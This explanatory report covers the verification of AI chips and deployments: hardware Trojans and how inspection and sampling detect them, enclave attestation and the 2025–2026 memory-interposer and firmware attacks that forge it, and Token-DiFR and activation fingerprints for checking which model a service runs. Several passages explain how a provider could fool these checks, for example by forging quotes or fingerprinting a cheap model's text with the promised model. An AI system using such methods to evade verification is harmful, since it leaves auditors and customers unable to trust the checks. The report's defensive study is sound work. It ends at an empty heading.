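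Their software found all 24 of the red team's replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. At 28 nm it cut false alarms among replaced cells from 343 to 91, but at 65 nm it raised more than 5,000 because it misclassified bright specks as vias. The red team had chosen its replacements at random, however, and a skilled attacker would replace a cell with one that looks similar. To show what such an attack could do, Dorschel and colleagues swapped two cells in the 28 nm layout of a small processor, which then treated every program as having the highest privileges. They did not manufacture the chip. A test of its privilege checks would expose this crude Trojan, but one with a rare trigger would need more swaps.

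The remedy with the least overhead is to leave the look-alike cells out of the design. An attacker could still insert one, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Barring nine cell types from the 28 nm processor increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. The cells must be excluded before manufacture, so this remedy cannot help a verifier with chips already in a data centre. It also protects only against swapped cells. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers in four teams tried to leave attackers no openings in 7 nm layouts, but even their highly optimised layouts still had some.

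Large AI processors would take much longer to image than these test chips. The 28 nm chip took 36 hours for slightly less than one square millimetre. At that rate, imaging a processor of 800 square millimetres with one microscope would take more than three years, and current AI processors have even smaller features. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests dividing the work among many electron beams and several copies of the chip, or scanning only critical parts such as the security module.

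### Changes that leave the wiring intact

An attacker can also change what a cell does without replacing it. Foundries add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Becker and colleagues showed that applying the wrong dopant to parts of a gate can fix its output at 1 or 0 while every wire stays in place.

They applied this to a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator encrypts a secret 128-bit value with a secret 128-bit key, so an attacker has a 1 in 2^128 chance of guessing an output. The Trojan fixes the whole key and all but 32 bits of the value. Anyone who knows the fixed bits has only about 4 billion possibilities to try. The output still looks random to everyone else because it is encrypted, and it passed NIST's statistical tests.

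The generator also tests itself whenever it starts, by processing a known input and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the results with a stored value. An attacker can simulate this test in advance and try different fixed bits until the checksum matches, which takes a few billion attempts. The altered generator then passes its self-test and still reports real manufacturing faults.

Becker and colleagues thought that finding such changes with a microscope would be impractical in a large chip. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, soon showed that an electron microscope can detect them. They stripped a purpose-built chip down to its contact layer, just above the transistors, and could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and underlying silicon. However, this layer can need up to 16 times as many images as a layer of metal wiring, and *Two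 Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) concluded that the technique suits only a small number of chips. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026) describes newer equipment that combines layer removal with the microscope, so that air does not contaminate the sample between the two steps.

### Infrared inspection of a working chip

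Electron microscopy destroys the chip it examines, so it cannot be used to check a chip that will stay in use. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) proposed a cheap way to inspect such a chip. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at about 1,000 to 1,100 nm, which ordinary camera sensors can still faintly detect. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera, lit the back of a chip with 1,070 nm lamps and photographed the circuits through the silicon. The chip can stay on its circuit board, but its package must leave the back of the silicon exposed, as many modern packages do.

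The sharpest image had a resolution of about 1.1 micrometres per pixel, close to the limit for this light. A logic gate on a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the method cannot show a swapped cell. It also cannot show dopants. But an inspector can use it to count a chip's main blocks and estimate the size of a memory to within a few rows or columns, even on much newer chips. This is enough to expose many counterfeits or a sizable extra circuit.

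Huang recommends combining the infrared pictures with a self-test. A Trojan can defeat a self-test with extra circuitry that supplies the expected answers, but this circuitry must be larger when the test depends on more internal data. He roughly estimates that a few extra bits of data at 28 nm would require several square micrometres of added logic, enough to change the infrared picture. He did not test this against a real Trojan. The self-test would also have to be stronger than the random number generator's self-test, which Becker's team defeated without adding any circuitry.

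### How many chips to destroy

A verifier who wants to see individual cells still has to destroy some chips and draw conclusions about the rest. As with other random checks, if a fraction s of a large batch is altered, k random picks include at least one altered chip with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k.

The number of chips a verifier must destroy depends mostly on how the attacker works. Someone who changes the layout file before production alters every chip, so s is 1 and checking a single chip is enough. Someone who slips substitutes into a shipment may alter only a few. If 1 in 100 chips is altered, the verifier must destroy 299 to have a 95% chance of picking an altered one. At $30,000 each, the price that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses for Nvidia's H100 processor, they would be worth about $9 million. If the verifier destroys only ten and finds nothing wrong, it can say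 with 95% confidence only that less than about 26% of the batch is altered.

Very rare alterations are impractical to detect here too. If 10 chips in a batch of 10,000 are altered, the verifier must destroy about 2,600 to have the same 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one is altered, the verifier must destroy 9,500.

These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognises each one with probability d, s × d replaces s in the formula. With one chip in ten altered and d at one half, the verifier needs 59 chips instead of 29. This correction works for accidental misses, such as those caused by dust over the altered cell, but not if the attacker has swapped two cells that look identical, because the laboratory will then miss the swap on every chip, however many it destroys.

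The verifier should draw the sample after delivery so that the manufacturer can't predict which chips will be inspected. The verifier should then guard the remaining chips, because someone could replace them after the inspection.

### What rival states would have to solve

Puschner's team assumed that the layout file was free of Trojans. A state that buys chips designed by a rival cannot assume this, because the designer may have put a backdoor in the file. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore lists "hardware design attestation" as an open problem. Engineers first describe a chip in a language much like program code, and software turns this description into a list of connected gates and then into a layout. Inspectors would have to show that the chip matches the layout and that the layout matches the description. Running the design software again may not confirm the second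 match, because the software can produce a different layout each time. Running it for a modern design can also occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Inspectors could instead reconstruct the circuit from microscope images, as chip companies already do in patent disputes. In early 2025, researchers were doing little or no work on most of the problems on the paper's list.

The designer would also have to disclose at least the parts of the design that matter for security, which are normally trade secrets. Inspectors who examined only the security module would need to confirm that it controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy. The designer usually holds the key used to approve new firmware, the chip's built-in software, so the other state would need a way to cancel that key. Inspectors may have to use a microscope to read firmware that is permanently stored in the chip, because malicious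 firmware could be written to misreport its contents.

A chip that passes all these comparisons may still be insecure. The EUCLEAK flaw was in Infineon's own code, so the affected chips could have matched their design perfectly. The paper therefore also calls for simple, open designs for the security parts, mathematical proofs that those designs behave as specified, and expert teams that try to break them. This work is best done before production, since owners usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself. Replacing 4 million H100 processors, roughly the number of data-centre processors that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion.

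## Secure enclaves: hardware that signs a statement of what it runs

A chip can match its design and still run software nobody agreed to. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about its software, lets a remote customer check what the chip is running. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that should keep its contents secret and unaltered even if the machine's operator is hostile. But researchers have broken enclaves repeatedly since Intel brought them to ordinary processors in 2015, and in autumn 2025 they showed that a machine's owner can forge the statement with equipment costing less than $1,000.

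Intel's first version, SGX, protects a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cloud companies run many virtual machines on one server under a control program called a hypervisor, which can normally read everything inside them. TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt each machine's memory so that the hypervisor can't read it. Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia added a similar mode called Confidential Computing to its H100 GPU in 2023.

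### From a key in the chip to a signed quote

Attestation begins at the factory, where the maker gives each processor its own secret key. This key certifies other keys, which sign the attestations, and a chain of certificates links them all to the maker. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that without this chain, a customer would know only that some key had signed the attestation.

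When the protected machine starts, the hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software it loads. This short value changes if anyone alters a single bit of the software. Each stage of start-up can hash the next stage before handing over control and add the result to a running record that later software cannot rewrite.

The verifier then sends a random number and asks the hardware for a quote, which is a signed statement containing the measurement, the firmware version numbers and the random number. An old quote would contain the wrong number, so the operator can't change the software and reuse a quote from before the change.

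Finally, the verifier confirms that the certificates lead back to the maker, that the firmware version has no known flaws and that the measurement has the expected value. To work out that value independently, someone must build the software from its source code and hash the result. This works only if building the same code always produces an identical result, and for many programs it doesn't.

The laboratory that tested the hospital's model could publish the expected value along with its results. The measured software would include hashes of the weights, the system prompt and the filter that blocks doses outside the approved range. It would also include a small start-up program that loads only files that match those hashes. The company Tinfoil uses a similar design, in which the first program to run enforces a measured configuration file. The hospital's software would check the quote and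 then encrypt each question so that only the attested machine could read it. The provider could keep its weights secret, because the hospital needs only their hash.

Anything outside the measurement can change without affecting the quote. If the provider left the system prompt out, attestation would not detect an edit like the one to Grok's prompt. Gloria Z reports that the security company Trail of Bits found incomplete measurement to be a major source of vulnerabilities when it audited WhatsApp's enclave design. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, points out that attestation also does not show that the measured code is correct.

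GPUs need their own attestations. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the customer checks both a TDX quote for the virtual machine and a report from the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted link to the processor only after the attestation succeeds. The evidence is less complete for the largest models, which need several linked GPUs. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), customers of Nvidia's B300 systems cannot yet get attestation of the software that manages the links between GPUs, or of the tables that route data across them.

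The encrypted connection to the attested machine is another weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covered research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who examined seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection. All seven let an attacker show the customer a genuine machine while the customer encrypted data for a different one. The affected systems included the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

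### Why AI governance proposals rely on attestation

The alternatives to attestation are slower or less flexible. A manufacturer could build one model permanently into a chip's circuits, but companies replace their models too often to want such chips. A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced an answer, but Gloria Z writes that generating the proof slows the model down by several orders of magnitude. By contrast, *The Serialized Bridge* reports that inference dominated by computation ran at close to normal speed on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs in confidential mode.

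Companies also have commercial reasons to build attestation into their products. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use enclaves to convince users that nobody at the company can read their data. An auditor could request the same attestations that a user's phone receives. If the code in the enclave sends every request through a safety filter and a log, the auditor can confirm this without reading anyone's conversations.

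However, a quote covers only one virtual machine. The operator can start a second one on the same server with a different model and no filter, and the first machine's quote will not change. Attestation can therefore support a claim about which virtual machine answered the hospital's question, but an auditor who wants to know everything a chip did needs other evidence.

### Breaks from 2018 to 2025

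Intel designed SGX for desktop uses such as protecting films from copying. Cloud companies then adopted it for servers, where an enclave shares its processor with strangers' software. These are some of the main breaks of secure enclaves up to October 2025.

| Date | Attack | What it defeated | Access and equipment | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Foreshadow | Secrecy of SGX memory | Software on the same machine | Patches |
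| 2019 | Plundervolt | Secrecy of keys in SGX | Control of the machine's software | Patches |
| 2023 | CacheWarp | Integrity of SEV-SNP machines | Control of the hypervisor | Patch |
| 2024 | BadRAM | SEV-SNP, including attestation | Access to the memory modules | Firmware fixes |
| September 2025 | Battering RAM | SGX memory and SEV-SNP attestation | Physical access, under $50 | Out of scope |
| September 2025 | WireTap | SGX attestation | Physical access, about $1,000 | Out of scope |
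| October 2025 | TEE.fail | SGX and TDX attestation, secrets in SEV-SNP machines | Physical access, under $1,000 | Out of scope |

The early attacks used software. Foreshadow exploited the way processors start on instructions before it is clear whether they will be needed. Plundervolt changed the processor's voltage until the processor made errors that revealed keys. Tapping the memory seemed much more expensive. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded which memory addresses a protected program used, although they couldn't read the data. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that such equipment was usually estimated to cost about $170,000, and that they brought the cost below $1,000.

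### The three memory attacks of autumn 2025

Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. They exploit a compromise that Intel and AMD made when they moved enclaves to servers. SGX on desktop processors protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. It encrypted the data differently at every write and could detect when someone had put old data back. Servers have to encrypt up to a terabyte at full speed, so the makers chose a simpler scheme. It always encrypts the same data at the same address the same way, so an eavesdropper can recognise repeats without decrypting them.

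Server memory encryption also lacked an integrity check, which would reveal that someone had altered or moved the encrypted data, and a freshness check, which would reveal that the data was out of date. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares memory without a freshness check to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates, where an old line still reads as valid if someone prevents a new one from being written.

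Battering RAM is an attack developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. It used an interposer that cost less than $50 and worked on servers with DDR4, the older type of memory. The interposer behaved normally while the server started and later redirected the processor to encrypted data stored elsewhere. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) explains that the researchers could read and change the memory of SGX enclaves. On AMD servers, they made the processor attest that a virtual machine with a backdoor was legitimate. Intel and AMD had issued software fixes for BadRAM, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, but these did not stop Battering RAM. According to KU Leuven, maintenance staff with access to the motherboard could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

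In the WireTap attack, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue recorded encrypted memory traffic on a DDR4 server without altering it. They matched repeated values and recovered the key that signs SGX quotes, all in under 45 minutes. Anyone with that key can sign a quote for software that never ran. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the researchers then used a forged quote to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that uses enclaves to keep its data private. They received the secret seed that its members share.

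Each processor has its own signing key, so someone who steals one key can impersonate only that processor. But Keysight points out that a verifier can't tell whether a stolen key signed a given quote. If the verifier accepts quotes from any genuine Intel processor, an attacker needs to compromise only one server anywhere to deceive it.

TEE.fail extended the listening attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and to TDX. Chuang and colleagues built the equipment from second-hand parts. They also needed control of the server's operating system, which the server's owner already has. They extracted a key from a machine with Intel's best attestation status, "UpToDate", and used it to forge a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements. The standard check accepted the quote at the highest level of trust. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine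 even with an added defence, ciphertext hiding, turned on.

Chuang and colleagues then passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI software with no protection, without breaking the GPU. Customers rely on software inside the processor's enclave to fetch the GPU's report, so someone who can fake the enclave can present a genuine report from a different computer. They demonstrated this with a chat interface for a language model. A dishonest provider could likewise show the hospital valid attestations for the promised model while answering questions with a cheaper one. When TEE.fail became public, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

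### New attacks in 2026

DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, was the first interposer attack on DDR5 servers to interfere with memory traffic rather than only read it. The interposer's parts cost $159, and an attacker can install it in minutes. It makes the memory discard selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. It runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

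DDRop also weakened a defence that Intel (2025) had suggested a year earlier in its reply to Battering RAM. The defence is a mode on newer Xeon processors that cryptographically checks the integrity of memory. It prevents DDRop from tampering with another customer's virtual machine, but an operator can still start its own machine and replace that machine's measurement with that of a trusted one. A cheating AI provider would want to use this second attack, because it starts its own machines.

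In November 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich published Mior, an attack that forges attestations on AMD servers without an interposer. *Mior* (2026) calls it a software-only attack. The operator needs control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, plus an attached device such as a graphics card, which an AI server already has. The attack leaves part of the memory-protection table uninitialised while the server starts. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported that the team read and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, a malicious machine produced attestations that described a harmless one. The team tested one processor model and thinks two older generations may also be vulnerable.

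### How makers restore trust after a break

If an attack exploits a flaw in software or firmware, the chip's maker can usually repair both the flaw and the attestation system. It releases an update with a higher security version number. The processor derives its signing keys partly from that number, so an updated chip has new keys that the old firmware cannot compute. The maker certifies the new keys and tells verifiers which versions to reject. A provider that skips the update then fails the check, as does anyone using a key stolen from the old version.

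The repair takes time to reach servers. AMD's security firmware for Mior is dated 12 August 2026, but when the attack became public in November, AMD did not plan to give server makers the matching platform firmware until December. Until a provider can install it, the hospital must either reject every unpatched machine and possibly lose its service, or accept quotes that the provider could have forged. Verifiers can also be slow to withdraw trust. The 2022 study SGX.Fail found that vulnerable machines kept their trusted status for months after researchers disclosed the flaws.

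Raising the version number doesn't help if the fault is in the silicon. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update to the processor's built-in code can change how it encrypts memory, so servers with this fault will have it until their owners replace them. New keys would be as easy to extract as the old ones. According to the Ritual engineer, extraction takes about 15 minutes.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret seed from which a chip derives its signing keys. Someone with the seed can compute the key for any firmware version, so a quote with the latest version number no longer proves that the chip has been updated.

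### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD consider the memory attacks outside the protection they promised. Intel said it had stated this limit in 2021 and would not add Battering RAM or WireTap to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It took the same position on the third attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigations, on the grounds that SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. AMD did issue fixes for Mior, because its threat model already assumes that an operator may alter the start-up firmware.

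The security writer Bruce Schneier disagreed with this limit in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), where he argued that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Makers sell enclaves as protection from the cloud provider, whose technicians handle the servers. The objection is even stronger for AI agreements, because a provider under inspection may own the building, employ the guards and have months to work on a machine.

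The makers also exclude some attacks that need no physical access. TDXRay, an attack published in 2026 and demonstrated on Intel's TDX, reconstructs a user's prompts to a language model by observing which parts of a protected machine's memory the software uses. AMD's review, *TDXRay*, classed the techniques as known behaviour outside the SEV-SNP threat model.

The makers did publish the limits, and some customers ignored them. Several blockchain networks let anyone with a valid quote join from anywhere, including people with a server at home. Dionna Glaze, who worked on attestation at Google before moving to Apple, says it is a bad idea to try to remove the host from the parties a customer must trust. In a comment that the Ritual engineer quotes, she says the real use of the technology is to make it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data. That is valuable to a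 customer who trusts its cloud company, but it doesn't help a verifier who has to check that company.

### Guards, seals and approved machines

A verifier can insist that the machines stay in guarded buildings. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control, so an outsider with an interposer is unlikely to reach a server. But the verifier also needs proof of where a machine is. The Ritual engineer notes that Google's published firmware, running on a TDX server in a basement, would produce a quote that looks just like one from a Google data centre. Microsoft and Amazon sign statements that a machine belongs to them. Intel has specified a similar statement that any operator could sign, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, but had not released the tools for it when the engineer wrote. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations issue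 endorsements that would work across different makers' enclaves. If the operator won't sign, the Proof of Cloud project sends human witnesses to confirm who controls a particular machine.

The guards help more if they don't work for the hospital's provider. If the provider rents servers from a large cloud company, it would need accomplices there to attach an interposer. If the provider runs its own data centre, the guards are its employees, and its signature on an ownership statement adds little.

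The verifier could also accept quotes only from an approved list of individually identified processors. Chuang and colleagues recommend this for processors in places known to be secure, and several blockchain networks adopted some form of approved list after the attacks. A list makes keys stolen from unlisted machines useless, but a provider can still extract the key from one of its own listed machines and sign every answer with it. The verifier could catch this by counting answers per processor, since one server can't produce as many answers as a thousand. To avoid being caught, the provider would have to extract a thousand keys. At 15 minutes each, that would take one technician about 250 hours, or little more than six working weeks, though an operation of that size would be harder to hide.

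Enclosures can make tampering visible or destroy the secrets when it happens. In the late 1990s IBM sold a security processor, the 4758, that erased its keys if someone drilled into the case or exposed it to extreme temperatures. The 4758 was small, but an AI server needs cooling and regular repairs, and a technician replacing a faulty memory module has to open the same compartment an attacker would. The verifier would need to inspect each server before sealing it, in case someone installed an interposer during shipping, and to supervise every later repair. In November 2026 AMD announced chips built to resist physical attacks (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*), but these belong to its Versal line, not to the server processors that run SEV-SNP.

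A lasting repair needs new processors that encrypt data differently at each write and check that it is intact and current. Desktop SGX did this for a small amount of memory, but Chuang and colleagues say that doing it for a terabyte needs further research. Intel plans to phase out SGX for other reasons. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026, in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, that the company will concentrate on TDX and support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s, so servers with the old memory encryption could remain in service for years.

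Better memory encryption would not prevent misuse of the chipmakers' own keys. Anyone who can certify a chip's key can produce valid attestations for any software, even without a chip. Gloria Z therefore thinks that parties to an international treaty probably could not accept a system that relies only on chipmakers from one country.

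## Telling from its answers which model a service runs

Attestation depends on a signing key inside hardware that the provider controls. A verifier can avoid relying on that key by comparing the service's answers with those of a reference model, a trusted copy of the model the provider promised. However, two copies of the same model often produce different text, so the verifier has to decide how much difference to accept.

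### Faults in Kimi K2 and Claude

Moonshot AI lets anyone download its Kimi K2 models, and many vendors sell access to their own copies. In 2025 users reported that some copies worked worse than Moonshot's own service, mostly in making tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something such as run a search or open a file. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each vendor 4,000 requests and measures how closely its copy agrees with Moonshot's service about when to call a tool. Because the models' output is partly random, even repeated runs of Moonshot's own service agreed with each other only about 76% of the time for one K2 model and 84% for another. Moonshot therefore set the pass marks at 73% and 80%. In November 2025, two of 13 outside deployments of the first model and two of 14 of the second fell below these marks, and the worst of them scored 50.6%.

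An honest vendor can also get a low score. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run K2 honestly on vLLM, a popular free program for serving models. The first run produced 218 valid tool calls, against 1,286 from Moonshot's service. The count was low partly because vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model continued the user's text. vLLM also changed the format of empty messages and rejected tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the official pattern. Fixing these faults raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. Most of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service blocks such calls with extra software, which is not part of the published weights.

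The problem persisted, and in April 2026 Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* called the gap between the company's own service and third-party ones "widespread" and presented a broader set of tests. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is more time and hardware than most customers would devote to checking a supplier.

A developer can also damage its own service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the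 software that picks each word discard the most likely candidate. Whether this happened depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start the investigation that found the bugs until late that month. Its tests had missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

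### Why the same prompt gives different text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The service then picks a token at random, favouring those with high logits. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the service always takes the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

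In practice, a model set to temperature zero doesn't always give the same answer to the same input. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which a Qwen model received one input 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different texts.

The differences start with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Chips keep more digits but still round, and a model performs billions of additions, whose order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is processing in the same batch. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the lab says services give varying answers mainly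 because the load on their servers changes.

When two tokens have almost equal logits, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and every later token then depends on that changed text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found this effect especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

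Thinking Machines Lab also wrote software that fixes the order of the additions. If the provider and the verifier both used it on identical hardware, the verifier could rerun a prompt and require an exact match. But most providers use several kinds of chip and their own software, so a verifier usually needs a test that tolerates small differences.

### Token-DiFR: replaying an answer with the same random numbers

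Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues proposed such a test, Token-DiFR, in *DiFR* (2025). It removes the deliberate randomness, so any remaining differences come from rounding or real changes.

The provider and the verifier agree on a seed, a starting number from which both can compute the same long sequence of random-looking numbers. Many services already choose tokens by adding a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to drawing tokens with the model's own probabilities. A verifier who knows the seed can therefore work out which token the provider should have picked.

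The verifier then feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer into the reference model in a single pass. At each position, the model computes the logits for the next token from the prompt and the tokens the provider sent up to that point. The verifier doesn't have the reference model generate its own answer, because one early difference would make the two texts impossible to compare. Processing a finished answer this way is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

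Suppose the answer so far is "Take the tablet" and only three tokens could come next. The temperature is 1, so the verifier adds the random numbers to the logits unchanged.

| Next token | Logit | Random number | Total | Score if the provider sent this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| once | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| twice | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| daily | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The verifier expects "twice", which has the highest total. Any other token's score is 2.4 minus its total. An honest provider whose logits differ by up to 0.01 because of rounding would still send "twice". Its choice could differ from the verifier's only if another token's total were within 0.02 of the highest, and the score would then be at most 0.02. A compressed model might compute logits of 2.3 for "once" and 1.4 for "twice". With the same random numbers, the totals would be 2.4 and 2.3, so the provider would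 send "once", which scores 0.3. A verifier without the seed would have no reason to suspect "once", since it is the most likely token.

A single token is weak evidence, so the verifier caps extreme scores and averages the scores over hundreds or thousands of tokens. To set the threshold, it runs the promised model on trusted machines and records how much the averages vary. An average well above that range suggests that the provider has changed something.

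Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. In most honest runs, the provider and the verifier picked the same token at least 98% of the time. When the weights were compressed from 16 bits to 4, they agreed on 92% or 93% of tokens. Even with the wrong seed, they agreed on 76% to 85%, because many tokens are so predictable that the random numbers rarely matter.

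### What Token-DiFR detects and what it needs

The AUC measures detection here. It is the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from an altered service scores higher than one from an honest service, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. These results are for the largest of the three models, which is also the hardest.

| Change to the service | AUC with 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
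|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored intermediate results compressed to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature raised from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs came from two kinds of GPU. When the provider used an older GPU than the verifier, the two agreed on about 97% of tokens. When they used the same GPU but the provider set the wrong temperature, they agreed on about 99%, so the altered service matched the verifier more closely than the honest one did. When provider and verifier used matching hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. A contract that specifies the types of chip would make the test much more sensitive.

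The verifier also has to decide what counts as honest. One widely used program, running the largest model at full precision, had a higher average score (0.06) than the version of the model compressed to 4 bits (0.05). These averages exclude tokens that the verifier's settings would have ruled out entirely. Karvonen and colleagues excluded this program from their main results and left it to users to decide whether such differences are acceptable. If the contract doesn't specify in advance which differences are acceptable, an honest provider could fail the test because of its choice of software.

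Averaging scores can hide rare faults. To imitate a bug like Anthropic's, the researchers made the software pick one of the top two tokens at random 1% of the time. The ordinary average could not distinguish this from honest runs of the largest model. An average of only the most extreme scores detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

Batch averages also work poorly when a provider substitutes a cheaper model on only some requests, so the verifier would have to judge answers one at a time. If 1 in 100 answers is substituted, the verifier again needs 299 answers for a 95% chance of drawing at least one substitute. At 300 tokens each, that is about 90,000 tokens, which cost well under a dollar to process at typical prices. But if the test wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, the verifier should expect about three false alarms among the 299, roughly as many as the real substitutions. To reduce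 false alarms, the verifier would need a stricter threshold, and therefore longer answers to still detect the substitutions.

Token-DiFR needs the model's weights, the full input including any hidden instructions, and a provider that accepts a seed and discloses how it picks tokens. The hospital has none of these, but the laboratory that tested its model could keep a copy and run the check for the hospital. Some services generate text faster by having a small model draft tokens that the large one accepts or rejects. The researchers sketched a way to verify output produced this way but did not test it.

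For open models, anyone can run a simpler version of the test at temperature zero, where no seed is necessary. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Groq's scores were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. The other three differed more. Two used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. A dishonest provider could pass this test by using the real model only for requests at temperature zero.

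### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Besides the text, a provider can supply activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers the model computes while processing each token. Even when two versions of a model choose the same token, their activations differ slightly, so a few tokens can reveal a change that would take hundreds to find from the text alone.

TOPLOC, an earlier method, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. Activation-DiFR instead multiplies all the activations by a random matrix that both sides generate from a shared seed, which reduces thousands of numbers to perhaps eight. Random projections like this approximately preserve distances, so the verifier can compare the short lists. Karvonen and colleagues used Activation-DiFR to detect 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens.

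Activation-DiFR also sends less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. To detect 8-bit compression of stored results in Llama 3.1 8B, it needed about 0.3 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed about 0.6. For the largest model, with the provider and the verifier using different GPUs, Activation-DiFR needed about 7 bytes per token and TOPLOC about 32. The researchers add that TOPLOC's usual threshold, which is the same for every model, is too loose to detect compression.

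Neither method shows that the promised model wrote the text. Suppose the provider has a salesperson write an answer recommending a particular brand of painkiller, then runs that answer through the promised model and records the activations. The verifier runs the same text through its reference model and gets a perfect match, because the activations show only how the model processes the text. Token-DiFR would probably catch the forgery if the answer was long enough, because the salesperson's words would often differ from the tokens that the seed requires.

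Karvonen and colleagues argue that this matters less for a provider that wants to save money, because it must still run the full model to produce the fingerprints. But a model can often process an existing text three to five times as fast as it can generate one. A provider could therefore generate the text with a cheap model and fingerprint it with the promised one for perhaps a third of the normal cost, plus the cost of the cheap model. They recommend using both methods where a customer needs the most confidence.

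### Tests a customer can run alone

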